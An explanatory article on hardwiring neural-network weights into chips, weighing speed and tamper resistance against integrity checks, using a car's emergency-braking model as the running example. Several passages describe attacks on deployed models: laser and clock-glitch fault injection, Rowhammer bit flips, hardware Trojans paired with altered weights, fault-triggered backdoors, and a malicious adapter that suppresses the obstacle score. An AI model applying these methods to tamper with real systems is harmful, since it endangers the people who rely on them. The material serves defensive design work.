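# Building machine learning models into chips: speed, tamper resistance and the limits of integrity checks

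## What a deployed model is and how it can be altered

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and only a little on rules that a programmer wrote. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, and a device uses them to compute outputs from new inputs, which is called inference. Inference increasingly happens inside the machine that uses the output. As one measure of this growth, *Hardware-Software Co-Design for Machine Learning Systems Made Open-Source* (Tahoori, Meyers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved 223 AI-enabled medical devices in 2023, up from six in 2015.

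When a model controls something that can hurt people, its maker wants it to respond on time and wants to know that the device still holds the weights that passed the tests. The maker can build the model into a dedicated chip, which can respond quickly and predictably and may prevent software from rewriting the weights. Alternatively, the maker can leave the model in ordinary memory and check that it hasn't changed. Which approach works better depends on where the model is in the device and who could access it there.

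For example, an emergency-braking model in a car might have one million weights of 8 bits each, which take up 1 MB, or eight million bits. A camera supplies a picture every 10 ms, and the system has until the next picture arrives to decide whether to brake. It makes a hundred decisions a second, and at 100 km/h the car travels about 28 cm between decisions. Latency is the time from a picture's arrival to the model's output.

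A deployed model consists of its weights together with the code and settings that turn them into decisions on a particular device. Suppose a car's code applies the brakes when the model's score for "obstacle" exceeds 0.8. The score can't go above 1, so changing the threshold to 1.1 disables emergency braking without altering any weights.

### From the developer's file to the brakes

After training, the developer typically rounds the model's weights to 8-bit numbers, converts the model file to a format that suits the device, tests the result and approves it. The car then stores the file in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Some formats are read-only, meaning that the software that runs them offers no way to edit them, but this is little more than an inconvenience to an attacker. *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on protecting phone models from theft, notes that a predefined schema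 governs how such a file lays out every operation and parameter, and uses that schema to rebuild a writable model.

When the car starts, a program copies the weights out of flash, and the copy can be corrupted while the original stays intact. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers aimed a laser at a microcontroller (a small, cheap processor) during loading and forced bits of the weights to 1. Checking only the stored file would not reveal the change.

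A small change to a model's weights in working memory can do lasting harm. In the usual signed encoding, the top bit of an 8-bit weight counts for −128. Flipping that bit changes a weight of 5 to −123, while flipping the bottom bit changes it to 4. A device that only runs inference typically never updates its weights, so the error can affect every later decision. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) contrast this in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* with chips that train models, where further updates to the weights often repair the damage.

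Before the camera picture reaches the model, code crops it, resizes it and adjusts the brightness. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a systematic review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), describes an attack that altered only this preparation code. It succeeded against 81.56% of 320 mobile apps and required no knowledge of their models.

Arithmetic units then multiply inputs by weights and add up the products, layer after layer. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) lists stored weights and the intermediate results, called activations, as the typical targets of fault attacks on small devices. *TERMon* (2026), which proposes a hardware monitor for such devices, separates persistent anomalies, such as corrupted weights, from transient ones that affect only a single inference. A transient fault in the braking system spoils one of the hundred decisions in that second, and a controller that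 waits for three agreeing decisions can absorb it with a delay of 20 ms. A corrupted weight is present in all hundred decisions, so the controller may well receive three wrong ones that agree.

In the last step, the code turns the model's scores into a choice. In one experiment that Hommes and colleagues review, attackers briefly disturbed the clock of an 8-bit microcontroller, making it skip the rest of a loop in this step. The chip then classified every input as class 0. If class 0 means "road clear", a car using the model will not brake while the glitches continue, however good the weights are.

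### Four kinds of hardware, from soft to fixed

The hardware determines how many of these points an attacker can reach. Designers have roughly four options, including FPGAs and ASICs. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuit is set by a configuration file, called the bitstream, and can be changed by loading a new one. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is built for one task, and its circuit is fixed at manufacture.

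| Hardware | Where the weights sit | How a new model gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Processor or GPU | Memory, usually separate DRAM chips | Software writes new weights |
| FPGA | On-chip memory, the configured circuit or separate DRAM | Someone loads a new bitstream or new weights |
| ASIC with rewritable weights | On-chip memory or separate DRAM | Software loads new weights into the same circuit |
| ASIC with hardwired weights | The chip's wiring or read-only memory | Someone manufactures and fits a new chip |

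The model in an ASIC with rewritable weights can still be altered, because the weights are data in memory even though the circuit is fixed. Lee and colleagues note that neural networks usually need more space than a chip has, so accelerators (chips that specialise in neural-network arithmetic) keep weights in separate DRAM, and an attacker can target either that memory or the bus that connects it. Many chips can hold a 1 MB model internally, which removes the external memory and bus as targets during driving, but the weights must still be loaded onto the chip at start-up.

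FPGAs are a middle case because they run a model as a circuit but load it from a file. Tahoori and colleagues have a tool that compiles a trained model into a ready-to-use bitstream, the file that configures the FPGA. The car has to store and load the bitstream like any other file. By their figures, reconfiguring an FPGA in operation takes from several milliseconds to tens of milliseconds, so a car that did it while driving could miss one or more braking decisions.

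Hardwiring removes the memory an attacker would write to. Input preparation and the output step can remain exposed, and physical faults can still affect the arithmetic.

### Who could change it

An attacker with software access can run code on the device or install a tampered update. Tsiatsikas and colleagues review one demonstration, DeepPayload, which injected malicious logic into already compiled models without any training data and compromised 54 of 116 Android apps. Anybody can download a phone app, modify it and redistribute it, so that figure is weak evidence of how vulnerable a braking controller would be. The attack method is more applicable. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker who gains full privileges on the processor that feeds an accelerator can reach the model's data without attacking the accelerator. The same privileges may also give the attacker access to the braking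 threshold and the program meant to check the model.

An attacker who can run a program on the machine but has no permission to touch the model can still alter it by causing memory faults. The best-known method is Rowhammer, which needs no physical access. The program repeatedly accesses certain rows of a DRAM chip until electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. Random flips usually do little because neural networks tolerate a fair amount of noise, so the attacker has to find the few bits that matter. The published methods for finding them require full knowledge of the model. On phones, this requirement is a modest obstacle; one study in Tsiatsikas and colleagues' review extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps.

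Someone holding the device can interfere with the chip without changing its software. They can disturb the power supply or the clock, fire electromagnetic pulses at the chip, or use a laser, which usually means opening the chip's package first. Hommes and colleagues tabulate 17 earlier physical attacks on neural networks. Twelve used microcontrollers, four used FPGAs and one used a commercial accelerator stick. Nearly all aimed to cause any wrong answer rather than a particular one. Most of the evidence therefore concerns small, simple chips, and there is less for the kind of hardware that a carmaker might commission.

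A supply-chain attacker acts before the car is built. The attacker could be a supplier of training data, a maker of design software or a chip factory that adds a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit that the designer doesn't know about. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes an attack in which the manufacturer slightly alters the model's weights and builds a matching Trojan into the chip. The software model on its own contains no logic for misclassifying anything, and it passes the standard tests and backdoor scans. On an FPGA, corrupt design tools could do related damage by changing which weights go into which block of on-chip memory. A company that hardwires its model to protect it from software attacks therefore has to trust its factory and design tools more.

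Attackers can combine these categories. Hommes and colleagues trained a backdoor (a hidden response to a secret trigger) into small image classifiers, as a malicious supplier might, then set it off on a microcontroller with an electromagnetic pulse or a voltage glitch. The resulting fault is the trigger, so the camera input contains no trace of it.

### Faults with nobody behind them

Bits also flip by accident. A high-energy particle that strikes a memory cell can turn a 0 into a 1 without damaging the circuit. Engineers call this a single-event upset.

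On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising on autopilot pitched down for four to five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of the US investigators' records, lists 22 minor injuries. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to flight controls, and a recall of about 6,000 aircraft followed. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from Belgium's solar data centre, questions the solar explanation because no burst of solar protons was under way that day, and gives a cosmic ray as the most plausible cause.

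Airbus arrived at either version by elimination. According to the same account, it tested several scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled out the others. US investigators list the design of the flight computer's software as a possible contributing factor and describe the investigation as ongoing, so a bit flip has not been confirmed. The incident was not a machine learning failure, but a bit in a stored model weight can flip in the same way.

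SIDC cites an estimate of around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte in aircraft memory at the peak of a strong solar storm in November 2025. At that rate, the 1 MB braking model would have one flipped bit about every 17 hours at cruising altitude. A car at ground level would have far fewer errors because there is much more atmosphere above it.

### Checks, and what "unchanged" means

Engineers use check values to guard data against both attackers and accidents. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. The maker stores the hash of the approved model and compares the hashes of later copies with it. A bit check is a smaller code that takes less computation and is stored beside the data to detect or repair changed bits. The simplest is a single parity bit, which detects one flipped bit in a block but misses two.

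Anyone can compute an ordinary hash or a parity bit, including someone who has just changed the weights. A message authentication code is a check value that only the holder of a secret key can compute. With a digital signature, the maker signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the result with the matching public key. This suits a car, which has to recognise genuine updates but should not be able to create them. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, but detecting changes generally takes a separate check.

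The root of trust is the component that all later checks depend on and that nothing else checks, such as a small piece of read-only code that runs first when the car starts. A ledger record is an entry, such as a model's hash, in a log or blockchain designed so that no one can change past entries unnoticed. A load-time check runs once, at start-up, so it misses a bit that flips ten minutes later. A run-time check repeats during the drive and may compete with the model for the same 10 ms.

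These checks protect integrity, which means that the deployed model is unchanged from the approved one. Confidentiality is a separate property, and a thief who copies the weights breaches it without affecting how the brakes work. Research on models in phones and other small devices leans towards theft. In Tsiatsikas and colleagues' review, half of the defences address the theft of models, while only two of the 17 attack papers fall under integrity. A defence from that literature may therefore do nothing to protect a braking system's model from being altered.

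Integrity also doesn't guarantee that a model works well. Tahoori and colleagues observe that ordinary neural networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions such as fog or rain, and a braking model can misjudge a foggy road even if nobody has altered it. An adversarial example, an input altered slightly to provoke a wrong output, works on an intact model too. And if the file already contained a backdoor when the maker approved it, the hash will match, the signature will verify, and the car will run the model with the backdoor in it.

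## Models built into a chip's wiring: design studies and a first product

The most drastic way to keep a model's weights from changing is to build them into the chip's wiring, which leaves no stored copy to overwrite. Engineers have pursued this mainly to save time and energy. An ordinary processor fetches weights from memory whenever it needs them, and with a large model the fetching uses far more energy than the arithmetic. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) estimates that a GPU uses 201 picojoules for each multiplication by an 8-bit weight, of which 160 go to reading the weight from DRAM and one to the multiplication itself.

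*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces hardwired neural networks back to the 1980s and explains why they have become attractive again. A chip that could run only one network was of little use when every task needed its own, but a large language model handles many tasks, so a chip that runs nothing else may be worth its cost.

Three recent designs turn the weights of language models into circuits. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The designs are mostly intended for data centres and personal computers, but the same methods would work for a braking model.

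### From a number to a circuit

A general-purpose multiplier has to handle any pair of numbers. If the designer knows that one of the two will always be 0.375, most of that circuit is unnecessary. In binary, 0.375 is 0.011, or 1/4 + 1/8, so the circuit only has to add a quarter of the input to an eighth of it. Moving a binary number's digits one place to the right halves it, just as the same move divides a decimal number by ten, so moving them two places gives the quarter and three places gives the eighth. For an input of 80, the circuit adds 20 and 10 to get 30.

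The shifts need no logic gates, a chip's basic switching circuits, because the designer connects each input wire to a position two or three places further along. Only the addition needs gates. Li estimates that this single adder takes 16, compared with 250 for a general multiplier.

Subtraction reduces the circuitry needed for other weights. Multiplying by 7 takes two additions as 4 + 2 + 1, but only one subtraction as 8 − 1. Li cites an average saving of 30–40% of the adders. A weight of zero needs no circuit, so Li also rounds very small weights to zero and expects this to eliminate 15–25% of the multipliers in a typical model. The rounding changes the model slightly, so the maker has to test and approve the rounded version, which is the one the chip will contain.

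A neuron computes one output of a layer. To build one, the designer feeds each input through the circuit for that input's weight and adds the results. Repeating this for every neuron and connecting the layers produces a chip with no weights to load. Changing the 0.375 weight to 0.5 would require removing an adder and reconnecting the wires, which software cannot do.

### A simulated chip and a small FPGA test

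Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture gives every weight in a language model's layers its own circuit of this kind. Most of the evidence for the design comes from a Python script that estimates area and energy from typical figures for a 28 nm process, an older and cheaper generation of chip manufacturing. According to the script, a unit that multiplies an input by a fixed weight and adds the result to a running total needs 243 gates, compared with 1,180 for a unit that accepts any weight.

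That gap looks too wide. In Li's own worked example, a general multiplier has 250 gates. With the same circuitry for the running total as the hardwired unit, it has 337, only 1.4 times as many as that unit. Li also gives a more cautious ratio of 1.62, which allows for the extra wiring a real chip would need.

Li also tried the circuits on a small FPGA with 53,200 lookup tables, the configurable units from which an FPGA builds its logic. A hardwired neuron with 64 inputs needed 788 lookup tables, while an ordinary one needed 1,425, or 1.81 times as many. But for a complete network with 16,384 weights, the hardwired version needed 321% of the available lookup tables and did not fit, while the ordinary version used 21%.

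The two results are compatible. In the single-neuron test, both versions had 64 multipliers working in parallel. In the full network, the ordinary version must have reused a small number of multipliers, because 16,384 separate ones would have taken about 365,000 lookup tables at the single-neuron rate. The hardwired network needs a separate multiplier for each weight, because a multiplier wired for one weight can't be used for a different one. This lets it do all its multiplications at once, but it takes more area.

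The full-network test used about ten lookup tables per weight. At that rate, a braking model with a million weights would need around ten million tables, or some 200 of these FPGAs, even with cruder 4-bit weights. An ASIC would suit the model better. At 243 gates per weight, the model would need 243 million gates, or about a billion transistors at four per simple gate, and large modern chips have tens of billions.

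By the same calculation, TinyLlama, a small language model with 1.1 billion weights, would need about a trillion transistors. Li nevertheless projects that it would fit on a single 520 mm² chip. To get this figure, Li drops the separate multipliers and assumes that each weight takes up only four bits of read-only storage plus some wiring. But by Li's own figures, the storage alone would take up 528 mm², more than the whole chip. The projected price of $52 per chip depends on the 520 mm² figure, so it deserves little trust.

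Li's design also leaves an important part of the model, called attention, outside the chip. In this step, a language model compares the current token with everything that came before to choose the next one, which takes working memory that grows with the text. Li's design runs attention on an ordinary host computer, which exchanges data with the chip at every layer. In a 7-billion-weight model, the chip's share of the work would take an estimated 64 microseconds per token. The host's share would take 50–100 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop processor, which limits the system to 10–20 tokens a second however fast the chip is.

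Li presents the architecture as secure, but the security analysis covers theft of the model. Li estimates that copying the weights out of a hardwired chip would require more than $50,000 of specialised equipment, compared with about $2,000 to copy them from software. Li assumes the thief wants to resell the model, study a competitor's work or use the weights to design attacks, and does not test whether anyone could alter the model or its output. Making the weights harder to copy might slow down someone who designs adversarial examples, but it does not stop an attacker who controls the host.

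### Weights in the metal

A factory prints each layer of a chip using a patterned plate called a photomask, and a chip with a different pattern needs different masks. This makes the obvious way to hardwire a large model, with separate constant multipliers, very expensive. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost for GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. Even with 5 nm technology, the multipliers would cover 176,000 mm² of silicon and require more than 200 sets of masks, each for a different part of the model, at a total cost of about $6 billion.

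Their alternative, metal embedding, uses the fact that a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. A typical neuron in this model has 2,880 inputs, so an average of 180 inputs share each value. The chip can add those inputs, then multiply the total by their shared weight once.

Suppose a neuron has inputs 5, 2, 7 and 1 with weights 3, −2, 3 and −2. Multiplying each pair separately gives 15 − 4 + 21 − 2 = 30. Metal embedding reaches the same answer with half the multiplications:

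1. Wires carry the 5 and the 7 to a region of the chip for the weight 3. Other wires carry the 2 and the 1 to the region for −2.
2. Each region adds up its inputs, which gives 12 and 3. The inputs arrive one binary digit at a time, so the region only has to count how many of its wires carry a 1 at each step.
3. Each region multiplies its total by its own weight, which gives 36 and −6.
4. A small adder combines the regions' results into 30.

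With 2,880 inputs, the same method replaces 2,880 multiplications with 16. Each weight is set by the region where its wire ends, so changing a 3 into a −2 would require moving the wire to a different region.

Liu and colleagues laid out a test block with separate multipliers and again with metal embedding. The multiplier version took up 14.3 times the area of on-chip memory storing the same weights, while the metal-embedding version took up slightly less area than that memory. Metal embedding also reduces the number of masks, because all the weight-dependent wires run through four of the upper metal layers. Everything below those layers is identical on the 16 chips that make up the full machine, so the chips can share 60 of about 70 masks, including the most expensive ones. This cuts the estimated mask cost from $480 million for 16 separate sets to about $65 million.

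Liu and colleagues estimate that the first set of chips would cost $184 million, including manufacturing, tools and other one-off expenses. A later set with new weights would cost $44.3 million, because the factory could reuse most of the masks.

These are estimates for a machine that exists only as a design, but the evidence for them is better than Li's. Liu and colleagues designed the main components in full and used commercial software to place them and route the wires. The layout passed the standard checks and met its timing target of one billion clock cycles per second. Layout software has to find room for every wire, and wiring is the most optimistic part of Li's estimate. The figures for the links between chips and for the performance of the whole machine come from simulators.

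The machine's headline speed is 249,960 tokens a second, 5,555 times the 45 tokens a second that Liu and colleagues measured on an Nvidia H100 GPU. This is the total for many texts processed in parallel. With the maximum of 216 texts, each would advance at about 1,160 tokens a second. A braking system has one camera and needs each answer quickly, so the speed of a single stream matters much more than the total.

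A manufacturing defect, such as a broken wire, can permanently change a weight in a hardwired chip. Liu and colleagues leave spare circuits and error-correcting codes to future work. The maker would therefore have to check each chip against the approved model after manufacture, even though nobody could rewrite the weights later.

### Taalas HC1

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, announced a working hardwired chip in February 2026. The chip, HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights that Meta released in 2024. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the chip with a 6 nm process, fitting about 53 billion transistors on 815 mm². A team of 24 developed HC1 for $30 million.

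Those figures work out to fewer than seven transistors per weight, counting every transistor on the chip. A general multiplier of 250 gates takes about a thousand transistors. HC1 therefore can't use Li's basic scheme, which has a separate multiplier for each weight. Taalas describes its method as combining storage and computation at a density typical of DRAM.

Taalas claims that HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. At launch, heise online noted that this figure came from in-house tests and that no independent measurements were available. Its reporters tried Taalas's online chatbot and reached almost 16,000 tokens a second.

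| System running Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens per second | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | About 17,000 | Taalas |
| Taalas HC1, through the company's chatbot | Almost 16,000 | heise online's trial |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company |
| Nvidia H200 GPU | About 230 | Nvidia |

The trial is a partial check, since outsiders typed the questions but Taalas ran the service. But it makes a tenfold error very unlikely. Willison (2026) considered including a video of the same chatbot in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* but decided the chatbot was so fast that the video would look like a screenshot.

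The comparison with other hardware is less reliable because HC1 runs a coarser version of the model, with weights rounded to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits. Taalas admits that this reduces quality somewhat compared with GPUs running at higher precision. When heise online reported on the launch, nobody had established how much this matters for harder tasks. A maker of a safety-critical chip would have to test the rounded model, because good results from the original might not carry over.

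At 17,000 tokens a second, each token takes about 59 microseconds. The braking system has 10 ms between pictures, long enough for about 170 tokens. This suggests that hardwired arithmetic would not make a car brake late, although an image model does different work and response times for small models come from different experiments.

AMD (2026), a large maker of processors and GPUs, announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas. DQ Channels' *AMD acquires Taalas to sharpen its AI inference edge* reports that the purchase is complete. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, dates the completion to 17 November and takes the price from AMD's quarterly report. The price is about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions Taalas has not yet met. AMD plans to build systems that combine the technology with its own GPUs. In its announcement,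 AMD gave performance and efficiency as its reasons and made no claim about tamper resistance, so the price is not evidence that hardwired models are safer.

### What software can still change

Hardwiring protects a model's weights because they are part of the chip's physical wiring. An attacker with full control of the surrounding software can't change them. Rowhammer can't flip their bits because they aren't stored in DRAM, and a cosmic ray can't leave a lasting error in a metal connection. The chip also doesn't copy its weights at start-up, so they can't be corrupted during loading.

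This is a strong argument because it doesn't depend on the software being free of bugs. However, it covers only the weights that are in the wiring, and it doesn't cover hardware Trojans or physical interference with the chip. None of the three projects reports an attempt to tamper with a hardwired model.

| Design | Fixed at manufacture | Can still change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable Tensor Architecture | The large weight matrices in each layer | The host's software, the attention results and the choice of each token |
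| Hardwired-Neurons unit | The weights in the model's 36 layers | The tables that convert tokens to numbers, and the stored text history |
| Taalas HC1 | The weights of Llama 3.1 8B | Adapter weights, working memory and the length of text the model considers |

Li's design is the most exposed to tampering. For a model with 32 layers, the host computer receives data from the chip and sends back an attention result 32 times for each token. Malicious software on the host could replace any of those results. It could also ignore the chip's final scores and pick any token, because the host also handles that step.

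The Hardwired-Neurons unit computes attention on its own chips but keeps its embedding tables in rewritable memory. These tables, which are weights learned in training, convert each token into the list of numbers that the first layer takes as input. An attacker who swapped two entries would make the model process one token as another without changing the wiring.

HC1 accepts low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights that adjust a fixed model. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, an adapter changes the output from Wx to Wx + BAx. The matrices A and B are narrow, so they contain few numbers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000. Because Wx + BAx equals (W + BA)x, loading an adapter has the same effect on the output as changing W to W + BA, though BA can express only a limited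 range of changes.

Even the smallest adapter could ruin a braking model. The last layer often receives only zeros and positive numbers and combines them into one score for "obstacle". An attacker could sharply lower that score for almost every picture by adding a single row of large negative adapter weights, without knowing the original weights. A maker who hardwires a model to protect its integrity should therefore leave adapters out or check them as carefully as a full set of weights.

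Some of this exposure is specific to language models. Wright and colleagues point out that a chip with read-only weights must still store and move the intermediate results of attention, and anything the chip writes during use can be corrupted. They propose going further and using a physical material, such as a block of nanostructured glass, to carry out most or all of the network's computation. They expect that most uses would still need programmable electronics alongside it.

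A simple braking model is easier to fix in hardware. It can process each picture separately, with no growing history for an attacker to corrupt. The designer could also build the 0.8 threshold into the chip, so that it outputs only "brake" or "don't brake". An attacker could still alter the picture before it reaches the chip or change the software that receives the signal.

### Repairing a model that nobody can rewrite

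Suppose a carmaker discovers after selling 100,000 cars that the braking model fails to recognise overturned lorries. It can retrain a model stored in ordinary memory and send out new weights, but if the model is hardwired, every car keeps the fault until someone replaces its chip. A backdoor that got into the hardwired model before approval would also remain until then.

If a maker can repair the model in a car by sending new weights, an attacker who steals the maker's signing key or finds a flaw in the update software may be able to tamper with the model the same way. The maker therefore has to weigh the chance of finding a serious fault after sale against the chance that somebody breaks into the update system. Hardwiring makes more sense for a small model with a narrow task, which the maker can test thoroughly, than for a model that needs frequent correction.

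Chip companies discuss the same inflexibility as a commercial problem. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2026 that she expects GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because they can run newly developed models, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas*. The following month, AMD announced that it had agreed to buy Taalas, so it evidently expects a market for both GPUs and chips with built-in models.

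Taalas answers that new chips are cheaper and quicker to make than people assume. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports the company's claim that only two of a chip's more than 100 layers differ between models. Taalas says it can have a new design ready for the factory in about two months. Making and installing the chips takes additional time.

Liu and colleagues make a similar case using cost estimates. They estimate that their machine would cost about $275 million over three years, including two changes of weights, and that a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would cost $530 million. The GPUs can load new models at no extra cost. The saving depends on the speed they simulated, but the argument is reasonable for a data centre, where technicians can replace 16 chips in one building.

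It is much less convincing for cars. Li estimates that a set of masks for an older 28 nm process costs $2–3 million, or about $25 per car for 100,000 cars. Each car also needs a new chip and a visit to a workshop, and some owners will never bring theirs in. Li suggests hardwiring only stable models that their makers replace every one or two years, but a dangerous fault may turn up a week after the chips ship. Until the chips are replaced, the maker could send a software update that makes the car ignore the chip. That would contain the fault but leave the car without automatic braking, and it would give an attacker a way to disable the automatic braking too.

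A hybrid design keeps part of the model rewritable. Li proposes hardwiring the feed-forward layers, which hold 60–70% of a language model's weights, and storing most of the rest in on-chip memory. Li estimates that this would preserve 70–80% of the energy advantage. Adapters could make the rewritable part even smaller, because less than 1% of the weights may be enough to correct a specific mistake. The rewritable part still needs protection, but a run-time check has less to read. If 1% of the 1 MB braking model is rewritable, the check has to read 10 KB.

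The amount of extra hardware needed to make weights rewritable depends heavily on the technology. In *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic*, Kamal and Pedram (2026) design an image generator for superconducting circuits, which run very fast at very low temperatures. They estimate that making its weights rewritable would multiply the amount of logic by 6.8 to 11 and require extra memory. Memory is unusually expensive in superconducting circuits, so a carmaker using ordinary silicon would pay far less for the same flexibility.

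Another option is to make the chips replaceable. Li compares hardwired chips to the game cartridges of the 1980s and suggests putting them on standard plug-in cards or USB devices. A mechanic could then update a car's model without replacing the rest of its electronics. But a thief or a careless repair shop could also install a counterfeit module, so the car would need to check that the module is genuine instead of checking the weights. An attacker would at least need physical access to each car.

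A designer can build constant weights into an FPGA's circuit, as Li did, and correct them later by loading a new bitstream, without manufacturing a new chip. However, the maker then has to protect the update process again. An FPGA also limits the size of the model, and Li's network of 16,384 weights was too large for the chip. Designers usually have to shrink the model or reuse the same multipliers for different weights, and both choices affect how quickly it responds.

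## Response time: measurements on FPGAs and small ASICs

A chip designed around one neural network follows a fixed schedule, and each part of the circuit does its next piece of work on every tick of a clock signal. Its latency is the number of ticks, or clock cycles, per prediction divided by the clock frequency. *Real-Time Plasma State Prediction via FPGA-Accelerated Quantized Recurrent Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Gaytan-Villarreal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents an FPGA circuit that predicts the behaviour of plasma, the electrically charged gas in a fusion reactor. Each prediction takes 276 cycles at 104.7 million cycles a second, or 2.64 microseconds (µs).

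### Where the time goes

The designer decides how many cycles a layer takes by choosing how many multipliers to give it. A typical layer in the plasma model has 128 inputs and 128 outputs, and therefore 16,384 weights. Gaytan-Villarreal and colleagues used one multiplier for every 64 weights, or 256 in total. Each multiplier does one multiplication per cycle, and the layer finishes in 65 or 66 cycles. The number of cycles does not depend on the input values.

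The same arithmetic gives a rough response time for the braking model. An image model applies each weight at many places in the picture, so a million weights might mean 500 million multiplications. An FPGA with 5,000 multipliers running at 100 MHz would need 100,000 cycles, or 1 ms, if it used all of them in every cycle.

An ordinary processor has no such schedule, and its operating system may be running another program when the input arrives. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at DIII-D, a US fusion facility, in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* They ran a model with 160,000 weights once every millisecond on one processor core. With the core to itself, the model never took longer than 335 µs. When four other busy programs shared the core, the model missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. The researchers then told the operating system to run the model first, and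 the model missed none.

A GPU spends time launching each operation, scheduling the work and moving data through the memory system, according to *FPGA or GPU?* (2025), a review of published comparisons. Moving data can take far longer than the arithmetic. *Low-Latency FPGA Control System for Real-Time Neural Network Processing* (2025) compares an FPGA and a GPU running the same image model, which reads the state of a quantum computer from camera pictures. The model accounted for about 1.3% of the GPU system's delay. Around 98% came from the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer, and this part varied from one picture to the next. The FPGA version took exactly 4,054 cycles every time, and the whole FPGA system responded 119 times faster than the GPU system.

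An FPGA's response time is less regular if it depends on external memory. *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) describes a vehicle vision system on a small FPGA board. One of its circuits needs 4.7 ms by cycle count, but it reads large tables from external DRAM, which raises the typical time to 52.5 ms. When the researchers overloaded the memory with other work, the slowest run took 88.7 ms. Keeping all 1 MB of weights on a braking chip would therefore make its response time more predictable.

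### Average, worst case and throughput

Average latency is the typical wait for an answer, and worst-case latency is the longest possible wait. Throughput is the number of answers per second, which can be high even when each answer takes a long time. Gaytan-Villarreal and colleagues found that an Nvidia A100 GPU took about 1.1 ms to process one input and about the same to process 1,024 together. With full batches, the GPU's throughput was slightly higher than the FPGA's, but a braking system would have to wait more than ten seconds to collect 1,024 pictures.

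A safety argument depends on the worst-case response time because the car has to respond to what is in front of it even when the model is at its slowest. Suppose the braking model takes 4 ms on average but misses its 10 ms deadline for one picture in a thousand. At a hundred pictures a second, it would answer late about once every ten seconds. Que and colleagues note that ISO 26262, the safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, calls for evidence about the worst case rather than the average.

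One study ran ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, 100,000 times on several chips and compared each chip's slowest run with its median. The ratio was about 1.5 on an FPGA board, up to 4.4 on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles, and up to 23.6 on an Nvidia L4 data-centre GPU. The comparison favours the FPGA because it had no other work to do, while the L4 was in a shared computing cluster. A workstation GPU with nothing else running had a ratio of 1.07, which rose to 2.13 when another program used it too. Much of the variation comes from sharing the chip, which a carmaker could avoid by reserving a GPU for braking.

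Counting clock cycles can establish a worst-case response time, but only for the parts of a system that follow a fixed schedule. Timing runs is not enough, even with 100,000 of them, because the next may be slower. In Que and colleagues' design, the fixed-schedule parts take 11.6 ms per picture, but an ordinary processor on the same board supplies the pictures and occasionally causes a delay.

The system uses a watchdog timer that sends out the previous result, marked as out of date, if the new one is late. In tests with a simpler workload and a 100 ms deadline, it always produced some output within 110.2 ms. But if a pedestrian first appears in the image whose result is late, the previous result won't include them.

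### Neural networks at the Large Hadron Collider

Some of the best-documented fast neural networks are in particle physics. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN can produce collisions 40 million times a second, far too often for its detectors to record them all. At the CMS detector, the Level-1 trigger selects which collisions to keep. According to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025), it keeps about one in 400 and has 3.8 µs to make each decision. The beams cross about 150 times in that period.

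The trigger runs on FPGAs. To put neural networks on them, physicists developed hls4ml, a free tool that translates a trained model into a circuit design. *Fast inference of deep neural networks in FPGAs for particle physics* (2018) introduced the tool, which has since spread to other fields. *hls4ml* (2025) describes a classifier for white blood cells whose latency was a twelfth of that on GPUs.

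CMS uses two networks to look for unusual collisions that its conventional rules might discard. AXOL1TL examines particles and energy totals that earlier circuits have already identified, while CICADA works directly on the pattern of energy in part of the detector. *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger* (2023) reports that AXOL1TL takes two cycles at 40 MHz, or 50 nanoseconds (ns), and uses 2.1% of the FPGA's lookup tables. These figures come from the design software's timing report. In simulation, the circuit made the same decisions as a separate software version at all four thresholds tested. A carmaker would need this kind of check after converting an approved model.

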